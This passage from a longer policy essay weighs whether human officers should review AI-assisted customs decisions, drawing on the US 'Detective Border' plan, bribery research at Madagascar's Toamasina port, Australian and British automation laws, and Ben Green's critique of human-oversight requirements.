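The need to give reasons might justify requiring an officer, but not for every decision, because software that follows fixed rules can print its reasons. The staged system for Chinese tariff codes, for example, shows the legal note behind each step. But a neural network's risk score of 87 doesn't explain why the lamps are Chinese, and an officer who doesn't know how the software reached that score can't explain it either. The officer has to find grounds that hold up without the score, such as a parts list or a set of invoices. If the officer accepts the score and writes the reasons afterwards, the importer gets an explanation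 that played no part in the decision. So the need for reasons requires an officer when an adverse decision starts from an opaque score, and that officer has to work through the individual file rather than just sign the decision.

The officer who signed a decision may not be the person most at fault. If a manager sets the threshold for a flag too low, or gives analysts half a minute for each railway wagon, the manager is responsible for many of the resulting mistakes. The law could make the head of customs answerable for every automated bill and require the customs authority to compensate importers from its budget. Someone would then be responsible for every decision without an official having to handle each case.

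People who favour an officer in every case can reply that a director who answers for a million decisions does not really answer for any particular one. A court can ask the officer who signed a detention to explain it, and an officer who expects the question has a reason to read the file. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on whether officers who sign catch more mistakes, which experiments would have to test. It also works only if officers can refuse to sign without being punished for the delay.

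### A factory that moved to Vietnam

The premise about unusual cases is the strongest of the four. Suppose the lamp factory used to be in southern China. After the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, the factory's Chinese owner set up a company in Vietnam, moved the machines there and hired local workers. The factory now moulds the lamp bodies, wires them and builds in the loudspeakers, which still come from China. US law generally treats goods as Vietnamese if work in Vietnam turned the parts into a new and different article, a test called substantial transformation. Suppose the lamps pass this test.

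In trade data, this factory looks much like a fraud. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) lists Chinese ownership, financing, suppliers and components among the signs of "China-linked goods". It also says the president's economic advisers estimate the scale of transshipment by looking for products that faced the 2018 tariffs and for which China's share of US imports fell, while China's share of a third country's imports and that country's share of US imports both rose. Their broader method can count all of the third country's sales of such a product, including those it was already making before the tariffs, so the total could easily include the lamp factory's honest exports.

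The White House concedes that some of the shift reflects legitimate changes in production. It reviews five estimates of transshipment and related trade, which range from about $40 billion to $303 billion a year, and the highest may include goods that were substantially transformed. Those estimates cover whole trade flows, but the White House plans an AI-enabled "Detective Border" that would compare routes, ownership and factory capacity, and direct officers to the most likely offenders. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *White House Transshipment Report Signals Increased Scrutiny of Country-of-Origin Claims* (2026) warns that many companies that lawfully moved production out of China may now face more scrutiny.

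Better data can remove some of these false alarms without an officer's help. In *Exports in Disguise?*, Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues used records of individual shipments to measure how much Chinese trade passed through Vietnam on its way to the United States. For each product and quarter, they compared the value of Vietnam's imports from China with the value of its exports to the United States, and counted the smaller as rerouted. If Vietnam imports $30 million of Chinese lamps and exports $20 million of lamps to the United States, the whole $20 million counts as rerouted, even if every Chinese lamp stayed in Vietnam.

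They then made the same comparison within each province. This excluded, for example, wool yarn that a Swiss-owned factory in one province sold to America while clothing makers in other provinces used yarn from China. Vietnam's exports to the United States grew by $52.8 billion between 2018 and 2021. Rerouting accounted for 21.1% of that growth in the national data but only 8.8% in the provincial data. An even stricter test that counts only goods passing through a single company gives a lower figure, but it misses schemes in which neighbouring companies work together.

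Finer data can also correct a crude pattern without an official, but it would not necessarily clear the lamp factory. Iyoha and colleagues found that companies with owners in China or Hong Kong accounted for more than half of the rerouting that the tariffs caused, and new companies for nearly all of it. The lamp factory is new and Chinese-owned. Companies like it are riskier, so a good model should give it a high score even though it has done nothing wrong. Buying more parts in Vietnam might not help much either. Zou and Gong (2026), in *Just passing through?*, found that the tariffs led firms there to buy more from local suppliers, but that a substantial share of the increase contained Chinese inputs.

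An official can inspect physical evidence in person. Eric Choy, who runs trade remedy enforcement at US customs, said in a December 2025 discussion (Homeland Security and Defense Forum, *Innovation in a Dynamic Trade Environment*) that staff checking origin may have to visit the site, open up a machine and see which country's name is stamped on the parts. For work like this, he said, "you can't really take the human out of the loop". His colleague Shane Campbell said that AI finds what looks strange and officers investigate whether it matters. Campbell also said that officers outperform the technology in test after test, though he gave no figures.

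Real cases support Choy. In 2019 US customs investigated whether Newtrend USA was passing off Chinese glycine, a food and drug ingredient, as Thai. Officials visited the Thai plant, confirmed that it could make the product and reviewed its production records. They found no substantial evidence of evasion, according to International Trade Today (2019). Customs also cleared Vanity Art, an importer of bathroom cabinets from Vietnam, after questionnaires and on-site checks, according to GDLSK, the law firm that represented it. Visits can also produce evidence against the importer. In the first case under the Enforce and Protect Act, a US law against the evasion of certain extra duties, what officials saw at a factory in Thailand contradicted the importer's written answers, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From CBP's First Final Determination Of Evasion Under EAPA*.

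These cases are evidence for factory visits, but not necessarily for an officer behind every decision. The Vanity Art case began with a complaint from an American competitor, not a software flag. An officer who confirms a score from a desk at the port learns nothing about the machines in Vietnam. What a visitor learns must also reach the person who decides. In a case about pipe fittings, the U.S. Court of International Trade said the administrative record left out photographs and videos from a visit to a Vietnamese factory. Customs also had to ask the Department of Commerce whether extra duties on Chinese fittings applied to those only finished in Vietnam. No visit could have answered that question, because it concerned the scope of the duty order.

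Customs can't visit every factory, but it can write to the importer. Its analysis of trade data has led to a sharp increase in formal requests for information, according to the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied! This Week in International Trade (October 12, 2026)* (2026). The lamp importer could reply with the records that Arnold & Porter recommend keeping, such as parts lists, production records and evidence of factory capacity. Customs expects importers to apply the result to all their similar shipments, so an officer who studies the factory once may settle the origin of fifty containers. This supports assigning an official to each disputed pattern, which would take far fewer officials than reviewing every container.

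If only unusual cases go to an official, the software has to identify them, and it may not be able to. The lamp factory is unusual because of what happens on its floor, but in the data it looks like an ordinary cheat, so the software could issue the higher bill without referring the case. This is the best reason for having an official in every case. It holds only if the official asks for the factory's records before deciding, because an official who sees only the data can't tell the factory from a cheat either.

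## The case for less human discretion

Customs officers rarely have time to ask for a factory's records before they decide. Those who want to reduce the human role in customs argue that there are too many goods for people to judge one by one, and that some officers take bribes. They want rules or programs to make decisions wherever possible, and officers to be kept for work such as visiting factories.

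### Sixteen million items a day

In 2025, 5.9 billion items worth less than €150 each entered the EU, more than 16 million a day, according to The Brussels Times' *EU scraps €150 exemption as imported parcels face new customs duty* (2026). The European Commission's *Goods bought online* reports that the number grew by 75% between 2022 and 2023 and almost doubled the year after. Small consignments made up 97% of shipments in 2025, and the European Commission (2026) has said that customs cannot control them adequately with traditional methods.

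On 1 July 2026 the EU began charging a €3 duty on each of these items, and in September Euronews' *EU halves cheap parcel influx in bid to rein in Chinese e-commerce* (2026) reported that arrivals had halved. That would still leave about eight million items a day. Checking each one for a minute would take nearly 17,000 officers working eight-hour shifts every day of the year.

But supporters of human review want an officer to decide only when the decision would go against the trader, which is rare. In 2024 EU customs refused 13 items for every million it released, according to the European Commission. At that rate, 5.9 billion items would lead to about 77,000 refusals a year, or some 210 a day across 27 countries. Officers could easily make all of those decisions themselves.

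Customs probably misses many violations. An EU-wide investigation in 2025 found that more than 60% of low-value goods broke product or safety rules, The Brussels Times reported. The investigators may have picked risky goods, so the true share could be much lower. If it were only 1%, customs would have to refuse 59 million items a year, or about 160,000 a day, to stop them all. The argument from scale is therefore weak at today's rate of refusals, but it would become much stronger if software got good at finding violations, because each one it finds needs an adverse decision.

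The EU's customs reform also applies automation to decisions in the trader's favour. It creates a category of "trust and check traders", businesses that meet strict criteria and give customs comprehensive information about their goods. According to the Council of the EU, they will in some cases be able to release their goods into the EU without active customs intervention. Importers will have no reason to contest a release, so disputes will be about who gains or loses this status. Losing it is an adverse decision even if all the company's goods still enter the EU.

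### The Detective Border

The United States has a more ambitious plan, the "Detective Border," which the White House described in August 2026. It would use AI to analyze every shipping manifest, certificate of origin and bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the goods). The system would combine shipment data with routing histories, product codes, company ownership records and indicators of factory capacity. At the ports, software would compare X-ray images, packaging and container markings with the declaration. American customs already uses AI for targeting and reading scans, but the combined system was still in development when Fortune reported on it.

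The White House names four methods without explaining them in detail. Anomaly detection looks for breaks in a pattern, such as a Vietnamese supplier whose sales triple just after a tariff on China goes up. Link analysis traces connections between companies, and would show that the lamp factory's owner also owns a company in southern China. Capacity validation checks whether a factory could have made what it ships, since a plant with machines for 20,000 lamps a month cannot honestly export 60,000. "Mirrored-flow verification" compares one country's record of its exports with another's record of its imports. In *Trump signs order to tighten customs enforcement, curb tariff cheats*, Lucey, Woodhouse and Curtis report a $112 billion gap between the exports to America that China reported for 2025 and the imports that US customs recorded.

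The supply-chain software company Exiger already makes comparisons of this kind, and the White House used its results. Exiger looks for goods that enter a third country and leave for the United States under the same six-digit code, at a similar value and within 90 days. It also uses satellite images and data on parts and equipment to test whether a factory could have done the work it claims. The lamp factory might do well on these tests, because the loudspeakers enter and the lamps leave under different codes, and the factory has the machines to mould and wire the lamps.

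Officials can make software less likely to mistake an unusual but honest factory for a fraud by giving it the same facts that an inspector would look for on a visit. The White House says the system should help to distinguish real foreign investment from illegal transshipment. But someone has to collect those facts first, and a factory that opened last year may not appear in any record of production capacity. A dishonest company can also buy a few machines for show.

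Once the system pointed officers to a suspect, customs would act on the findings through seizures, duty bills, penalties or bans on importing. The White House does not state whether an officer must check a finding before acting on it. The law firm blog International Trade Insights (2026) expects customs to ask for documents more often and in more detail, so for many importers the first sign will be a letter. Some cases could lead to prosecution. The Justice Department made trade fraud a top priority for prosecutors on the day the White House published its plan, according to Cooley's *White House Steps Up Trade Fraud Enforcement With AI*.

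The plan relies on Executive Order 14411, which President Trump signed on 3 June 2026. The order's text, the White House's *Strengthening Customs Enforcement* (2026), mentions neither AI nor human review, although Lucey and colleagues reported that the order would increase the use of AI. The order mainly contributes data to the Detective Border by requiring importers to disclose their owners, affiliated companies and expected volumes, and details of how and where suppliers make the goods.

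The order also reduces officers' discretion in a way that doesn't require AI. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to set a floor under reduced penalties, at no less than half the amount first assessed, unless exceptional circumstances affect national security. Repeat offenders would get no reduction. Suppose customs assesses a $100,000 penalty against the lamp importer, and an officer later concludes that the importer made an honest mistake that still deserves some penalty. Under such a floor, the officer could not reduce the penalty below $50,000.

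Importers would also have to stay in "good standing", which customs would define partly by their record of compliance, and those who lost it could no longer import. The order does not itself change the legal standards (Morrison Foerster, 2026). It directs the department to take steps towards the penalty floor within 90 days and to require good standing within 180 days, a deadline that passed on 30 November. If the rules follow the order, a mistaken finding will cost an importer more, and an officer who doubts a finding will have less room to reduce the penalty.

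### What the enforcement figures count

American enforcement has increased. In the 526 days after the inauguration of January 2025, customs identified 323,677 shipments with discrepancies after release, up from 93,744 in the 526 days before, according to the White House. The additional revenue it assessed rose from $9.6 billion to $25.8 billion. The White House attributes the work to "existing authorities", and the Detective Border was not finished, so these figures are not a test of the AI.

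The figures could not measure accuracy anyway, because a count of discrepancies doesn't show how many of the tool's flags were right or how many bad shipments it missed. Customs could triple the count by reviewing three times as many shipments with the same tool, or with no tool. The goods and tariffs also changed between the two periods. When tariffs differ more from country to country, traders have more reasons to cheat and more chances to make honest mistakes, so there were probably more discrepancies to find.

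US customs also did more of the work that depends on people. In July 2026, Customs and Border Protection announced that it had found a record $1 billion in unpaid duties under the Enforce and Protect Act (CBP, 2026). Its investigators had travelled to countries including Mexico, Thailand and India to inspect factories.

The average assessment fell from about $102,000 to about $80,000 per shipment, which may mean that customs is now finding smaller errors. Importers can still challenge these assessments, so customs may never collect some of the money. To test the tool fairly, customs would need to inspect a random sample of shipments alongside the flagged ones and compare the rate of violations in each group. The White House accepts that it cannot yet measure the net effect of its policies on transshipment.

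### Bribery in Madagascar and Colombia

The argument from integrity has better evidence. Some of the best comes from Toamasina, Madagascar's main port. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) studied import declarations there from 2015 to 2018. The port had about 16 inspectors at a time, and each earned roughly $11,000 a year and oversaw the collection of about $17 million in taxes. In a survey of inspectors across the country, only 23% believed that their colleagues acted with integrity, and only 6% believed that customs punished unethical conduct.

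Toamasina had a rule to prevent bribery. When a broker registered a declaration, the computer had to send it to the inspector on duty with the fewest open files. Fast inspectors would get more files than slow ones, but brokers could not choose their inspector. An inspector who handled a certain share of all declarations should therefore have handled about the same share of each broker's. The measure of suspicion is the difference between the two:

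*E = S − P*

*S* is the share of one broker's declarations that went to a particular inspector over half a year, and *P* is that inspector's share of all declarations at the port. A typical broker registered 173 declarations in half a year. An inspector who handles 8% of the port's declarations should get about 14 of the broker's. If the inspector gets 52, or 30%, then *E* is 22 percentage points. Some excess will occur by chance, so Chalendard and colleagues simulated random assignment thousands of times and counted only the pairs whose excess was very unlikely to be due to chance.

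About 10% of declarations went to an inspector who handled the same broker's declarations suspiciously often. These declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, but the inspectors cleared them faster, reported less fraud and made smaller corrections to their value. Without the scheme, the average tax on these declarations would have been 26% higher, and the port's total revenue 3% higher. In any half-year, the two worst inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses. The scheme sent the most corrupt inspectors the most valuable declarations, so they collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues and would have looked good in a performance review.

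Chalendard and colleagues infer bribery from these patterns, computer audits, visits to the port and the survey. They did not observe any bribes directly. The inference seems sound, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason why the riskiest declarations would keep reaching the same inspectors and be treated the most leniently.

Giving inspectors better advice did little to help. In a separate randomised trial in Madagascar, inspectors received detailed comments on the risks of some declarations. They reported more fraud, but revenue hardly changed, especially on the declarations with the most tax at stake, according to the World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*. This is a problem for the view that AI should advise and an officer should decide, because a corrupt officer already knows which declarations are suspicious and can demand a larger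 bribe to ignore them.

In November 2017 Madagascar customs gave the job of assigning inspectors to GasyNet, an outside company that already helped with risk analysis. GasyNet used its own software to assign declarations at random, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared for a few months. Inspectors still judged the declarations, so the reform supports using a computer to assign cases, which is a more modest proposal than using one to decide them.

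Colombia went further in removing contact between traders and officials. Its 26 customs offices computerised import transactions one after another between 2000 and 2005. Eslava, Kinda and Laajaj (2017) used this staggered timing to study about 6,000 manufacturing companies in *Corruption, Custom Reform and Firm Growth*. They compared results before and after the change, between offices that had computerised and those that had not, and between companies that already imported and those that did not. This helps separate the effect of the reform from that of a general boom.

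Declared imports and tax revenue both rose at the computerised offices, and prosecutors brought fewer customs corruption cases. *The Costs of Bureaucracy and Corruption at Customs* (Laajaj, Eslava and Kinda, 2022), a later version of the research, attributes almost 40% of the increase in declared imports to less under-reporting, and the rest to a real increase in imports and to traders who moved their business to the computerised ports. Clearance times also became more predictable. Importers' sales rose by 5.2%, while the sales of non-importers in the same municipalities fell by 3.9%, so some of the importers' gain may have come at the non-importers' expense.

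Traders switched ports to deal with a computer, which is good evidence that the old system was a burden to them. But the trade they moved makes the reform's effect look larger than it was, because it counts as a gain at one port and a loss at another. The fall in prosecutions could mean that corruption had become harder to detect, although the rise in declared imports and tax makes that less likely. The reform also dates from the early 2000s and only put forms and transactions online. It supports reducing meetings between officials and traders, but it is little evidence on whether an AI system should set a penalty.

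### Laws that let a computer act for an officer

Many customs and tax laws give powers to "an officer", so traders can challenge a bill on the ground that a computer sent it. Some legislatures have ruled out that objection.

Section 126H of Australia's Customs Act 1901 lets the Comptroller-General of Customs, who heads the customs service, arrange for computer programs to make decisions and use powers that customs law gives to officers. The programs must run under the Comptroller-General's control, and the law treats their actions as the Comptroller-General's own. The section does not require a person to make adverse decisions. If it applied to the lamps, a program could raise the duty, and the importer could not have the bill cancelled solely on the ground that no officer had seen it.

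A law that treats a computer's output as the authority's own decision can also protect traders. The authority then finds it harder to disown its letters, and the trader has a decision to appeal against. In *Pintarich*, an Australian tax case from 2018, a man received a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him off interest if he paid a lump sum. He paid it, and the tax office then asked for the interest. The Federal Court held that the office had never decided to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching that decision.

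Section 103 of Britain's Finance Act 2020 similarly lets HMRC as an institution do anything that tax law allows an HMRC officer to do, with or without a computer. Taxpayers had challenged automated notices and penalties, arguing that no officer had issued them, so Parliament also applied the section to past acts, except in cases that taxpayers had already won. Import duty is a tax, so the wording appears to cover a duty bill for the lamps, but it is less clear whether it would cover a decision to detain or seize them.

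These laws determine who acted, but they do not give a program the judgement that some penalties require. This may be why British tax lawyers still doubted in 2024, four years after section 103 became law, that AI could lawfully set such penalties.

Australia has since reconsidered how it regulates automated government decisions. From 2015 to 2019, its "Robodebt" scheme used averaged income figures to claim repayments from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. In 2023 a royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the government began a consultation on one in November 2024. A smaller reform, effective 10 December 2026, requires organisations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions their programs make using personal information, if those decisions could significantly affect an individual. Like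 the EU's data protection law, this reform does little for importing companies because it concerns decisions about individuals.

### Who sets the threshold

Critics of this view reply that taking discretion away from officers shifts it to the people who choose the data, set the score that triggers an inspection and decide which traders to trust. Those people work further from the port, and importers never meet them.

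Evidence from Toamasina supports the critics. Before the reform, the scheme seems to have depended on people who could control the computer's assignments. Chalendard and colleagues believe that brokers bribed either staff in the customs IT department or the port manager, who had the authority to reassign declarations. After GasyNet took over the assignment, IT staff got around it, apparently by switching off, for short periods, the trigger that sent new declarations to GasyNet. They withheld 7.2% of declarations this way. The suspicious pairings reappeared only among these declarations, often between the same brokers and inspectors as before.

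A person who controls the system can also affect far more goods than an officer at the port. An officer who takes a bribe can release one container, but a programmer who exempts a supplier can release everything that supplier ships. Unfairness in the system is also harder to see. An importer whose lamps an officer detains for a bad reason at least has a dated notice, but if someone at headquarters lowers the threshold for Vietnamese goods from 80 to 70, thousands of importers may wait longer without any notice of the change.

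Most of this discretion is legal. The White House has sorted more than 40 countries and trading blocs into three tiers to show where enforcement should concentrate, and someone had to decide where each belonged. Executive Order 14411 also directs customs to rank importers by risk, using their compliance history, audit results and "other things". The order creates no right that importers can enforce against the government. An importer in a bad tier could be affected on every shipment without ever receiving a decision that explains why.

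Those who favour less discretion have a good answer to the point about corruption. Fixed rules make cheating easier to measure, even when they fail to prevent it. The scheme in Toamasina could be detected because there was a fixed rule to compare it with. GasyNet identified the withheld declarations by checking its own list against the list of goods that customs had cleared. If the port manager had been free to pick any inspector for any file, the same favouritism would have looked like ordinary management. Even with the rule, the manipulation came to light only after about a year.

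That answer works less well for thresholds. The assignment rule determined how many of a broker's files each inspector should get, but no rule determines whether the threshold for Vietnamese lamps should be 70 or 80. To judge that choice, an outsider would need the reasons for each change and the results of inspections above and below the threshold. Customs has a good reason not to publish this information, because smugglers would use it. It could show the information to an independent auditor in confidence, but an importer would then have to trust the auditor instead of the officer.

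## The case that oversight rules give false assurance

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that people mostly can't do the checking that human oversight policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty tools look safe, and front-line staff take the blame when something goes wrong. Auditors usually arrive after an authority has started using its software, but Green thinks the hard questions should come earlier and that a promise of human review shouldn't settle them.

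### Three kinds of oversight rule

Green studied 41 laws, court rulings, manuals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Oversight here means a person's judgement when the software produces a particular result, such as an officer confirming a flag.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. An authority can get around such a rule by having someone approve every output, though the SCHUFA judgment has made this harder in the EU.

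Another fourteen documents, including Canada's directive, rely on human discretion. Discretion helps only if people can tell good outputs from bad ones, and according to Green, most of the experimental evidence shows that they can't.

The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and weigh all relevant information. Green replies that reviewers in high-stakes settings can usually disagree already, that explanations can make people trust a wrong output more, and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. This discussion leaves out how much time reviewers have, so the argument is weaker against a rule that gives an officer a day and the factory's records than against one that gives half a minute and a score.

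Green also borrows the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the machine. This matters less in customs when the officer can get information the software lacks, for instance by visiting the factory.

### Cover for a faulty tool

If officials don't trust a tool without frequent overrides, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it. Adding a reviewer lets them avoid that choice. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that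 can't change any is useless. Customs can partly avoid this problem because a score can be useful just by picking which container an officer opens, and the officer can then rely on what is inside.

The argument about blame rests on cases like one in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green would not excuse staff completely, but would judge them by whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to catch the error.

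### What the officer is for

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what that person should do. The paper calls one common mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that software is fast and people understand context, and assume that combining them will give both strengths. The combination can just as easily be slow and biased. The paper distinguishes nine roles for the person, applied here to a customs officer.

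| Role | What the officer would do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch a wrong tariff code, recognise an honest factory that looks like a fraud, or notice bias against one country's goods |
| Resilience | Keep goods moving when the system fails, or shut it down |
| Justificatory | Give the importer reasons |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the affected person by having a human decide |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision, or just take the blame |
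| Stand-in | Serve as proof that customs has done something about the risks |
| Friction | Slow the process down before it does harm |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that software might replace |
| Interface | Enter the importer's information and explain the result |

Correcting errors, justifying decisions and taking the blame require different powers. To correct errors, an officer must be able to change the outcome. To give honest reasons, the officer must understand the output but doesn't need the power to change it. An officer can take the blame without understanding the output or being able to change it. The World Customs Organization's advice gives all three roles to one officer, and half a minute per wagon is not enough time to perform them.

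Some of a human reviewer's roles also matter less in trade. Crootof and colleagues give less weight to protecting dignity when a decision doesn't affect human dignity, and a company's duty bill seldom does. A reviewer who slows the process down is useful before a penalty but only adds delay when goods are awaiting release.

Governments also have a legal reason to add an officer, because doing so may make their decisions harder for importers to challenge. Successful challenges to government algorithms in the United States have mostly concerned procedure. Teachers in Houston, for example, won a due process case because they could not find out how an algorithm had rated them. Crootof and colleagues warn that adding a human makes such challenges harder, even if the human has little influence.

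They take no side between people and software, and admit that they disagree about it. They advise stating the human's role and then regulating the whole system around it. American railway rules do this for automatic train control. Designers must ensure that the operator is warned in time to act and told what the system has done and why. Stating the human's role fills a gap in Green's argument, which is mainly about whether people improve decisions. An officer who gives importers honest reasons could be worth having even if the number of errors stays the same, but customs would have to state that this is the officer's job.

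### Twelve mistaken assumptions

In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. It lists twelve assumptions that lead to poor oversight, two of which concern the technology. People assume that a system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand unusual cases to a human. The second assumption fails for the lamp factory that moved to Vietnam, because its data look ordinary.

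Seven more assumptions concern how people and software work together. The first five are that the output doesn't influence the reviewer, that a decision isn't automated if someone supervises it, that a human and a machine together do better than either alone, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a tool's defects. The other two are that reviewers have the authority to disagree and the practical means to do it. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, and its advisers could override the result. But they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The "comply or explain" rule in the EU's customs code could put milder pressure of the same kind on customs officers.

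The last three assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have intentions that fit the role. On intentions, the EDPS cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, where staff could have stopped wrong debt notices but managers wanted volume. A customs service that judged officers by the duty they recovered would create a similar incentive. Its officers might become good at finding errors that cost the government money but miss those that cost importers.

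The EDPS still considers oversight worth having, if reviewers get enough time, training and support. But it agrees with Green that organisations shouldn't use reviewers as scapegoats. It also describes a proposal by the scholar Johann Laux that organisations should justify each system in writing and publish tests of how well their human oversight works.

### Green's test for a false-origin tool

Green proposes "institutional oversight" for high-stakes uses. First, the agency must justify in a written report why it should use the algorithm at all, and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Then the public or an elected body must review and approve the report before the agency can use the algorithm. The agency bears the burden of proof, and reviewers start by assuming that human oversight will not work.

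Suppose US customs wants to score shipments from Vietnam for the risk that their declared origin is false, and have an officer confirm each detention. It would first have to show that the tool doesn't cross a "red line". Green's examples are facial recognition and predictive policing, which many critics would ban no matter how accurate they became. A tool for checking goods would probably pass, although a score based on the nationality of a factory's owners might provoke a similar objection.

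Customs would then have to show how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. If the decision needs little discretion and the software is trustworthy, Green would let the software do most or all of the work. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is untrustworthy, Green would have people decide alone. In mixed cases, Green would have people decide by default and use the software only if careful research shows that it helps.

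The answer for the origin tool would depend on how customs used it. Picking containers to examine is mostly prediction, but applying the substantial transformation test takes judgement, and setting a penalty can too. Customs would therefore need to justify each use separately, and could not get a tool approved for picking containers and later use its score as grounds for a higher duty. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the British campaign group Open Rights Group, proposes a similar restriction for the UK. Public bodies would need fresh authorisation to repurpose a system, and approvals for high-risk systems would have expiry dates. An expiry date would suit an origin tool, because each new tariff changes who has a reason to cheat.

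To show that the tool is trustworthy, customs would have to test it on shipments of known origin. Opening a container of lamps won't reveal where the factory did the work, so customs would have to take a random sample of shipments, check their production records and visit some of the factories. It should also report the error rate for new Chinese-owned factories separately, because a tool that is accurate on average could still flag most of the honest ones.

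Suppose the sample suggests that 5% of shipments have a false origin, and that the tool flags 80% of those and 10% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 shipments, it would flag 400 false ones and 950 honest ones, so about 30% of its flags would be right. Customs must now show what the officers add:

- If they confirm every flag, customs detains 950 honest shipments.
- If they clear half of the honest shipments and a tenth of the false ones, customs detains 475 honest shipments and 360 false ones, and about 43% of detentions are right.
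- If they clear half of all flags at random, they override the tool more often than in the second case, but still only about 30% of detentions are right.

Green wants developers to run laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, because that is quick, and then with the staff who will use the tool. Customs could build the test files from closed cases in which a factory visit settled the origin of the goods. One group of officers would see the tool's score and another would not. Both would get as much time as they have at work. A third group could record an opinion before seeing the score, a method that Green finds promising. Customs would also need a plan for monitoring officers' decisions after the tool is launched.

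For the public stage, a federal agency could publish its proposal, invite comments and explain how it had responded to them. Customs could release error rates and trial results without telling smugglers which score triggers an inspection. Importers could then object to the weight given to Chinese ownership before any container was held, which they can hardly do by protesting a single duty bill. But American competitors could comment too, and some would want a stricter tool, while foreign factories have no vote. Public approval might therefore lead to more false flags.

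### Whether the test asks too much

Customs may not have the data for such proof. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, compare checklists with experiments as ways to check whether an organisation meets Article 14 of the AI Act. A checklist can easily confirm that a stop button exists and that reviewers have had training, but not that reviewers catch errors. Experiments can measure how well they catch errors, but require specialists, and results from one workplace may not apply in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiments as software and staff change.

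This objection is serious for a small customs service, though less so in X-ray screening. Officers can open the container to check a scan, and software can insert fictional threats into the images to test whether operators notice them, as the EDPS recommends. The service probably couldn't afford full proof for every tool that checks origin. But if it can't find out whether a tool's flags are right, it has little basis for detaining goods because of them. Green's standard of proof rises with the stakes, so customs might use a lightly tested tool to choose containers for a quick examination, but would need much better evidence before the tool contributes to a detention or a bill.

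A second objection is that nobody has tested the officers either. *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) argues that officials should ask whether people or software would do a job better, without expecting the software to be perfect. The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022) similarly recommends checking that a tool improves on the status quo, and adds that it needs clear goals and up-to-date data. Green also wants evidence before a tool is used. The disagreement is about what to do when that evidence is missing. In the mixed cases, Green's default leaves decisions with people, who don't have to show that they decide well.

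That default can do harm. If Madagascar's customs service had needed a long trial before it let software assign inspectors, the favouritism at Toamasina would have continued in the meantime. Green notes that an agency can reject a tool and still reform in other ways, but the test doesn't require evidence for those reforms. The objection therefore holds against the default, but not against the demand for evidence. Customs could answer the objection by holding unaided officers to the same standard as the tool, using results from the group that works without the score.

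Finally, a weak check may be better than none. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues recount that a later audit found 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

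This was not an experiment, and the reviewers may have had easier cases. But the gap is large enough that removing reviewers from a tool like this while it is still in use would be reckless, and Green explicitly rejects letting algorithms run alone as the answer. The Michigan figures are still a poor argument for adopting such a tool, since more than four in ten accusations were wrong even with a reviewer. A weak check also does harm that error rates don't measure. An officer who glances at the lamp importer's file may make a wrongful detention a little less likely, but if it happens anyway, the importer will find it harder to argue in court that nobody considered the case.

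## The case for human review on request

An officer who checks every adverse decision mostly sees the same data as the software, while an importer who objects can provide new evidence, such as the factory's production records. Some people therefore want software to make routine decisions, including adverse ones, as long as anyone affected can quickly get an officer to review them. The officer would consider all the evidence and make a new decision, rather than just check whether the software's was reasonable.

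Review on request would also take far fewer officers than reviewing every refusal. If EU customs refused 1% of low-value items, it would make about 160,000 refusals a day, and spending an hour on each would take 20,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. If importers challenged 5% of those refusals, 1,000 officers could give each challenge an hour. Importers who knew that customs was right could accept the decision.

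### Britain's 2025 Act

British data protection law now works much like this. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of GDPR Article 22 and took full effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may generally let software make significant decisions about people, but strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

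The safeguards apply if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a significant decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count.

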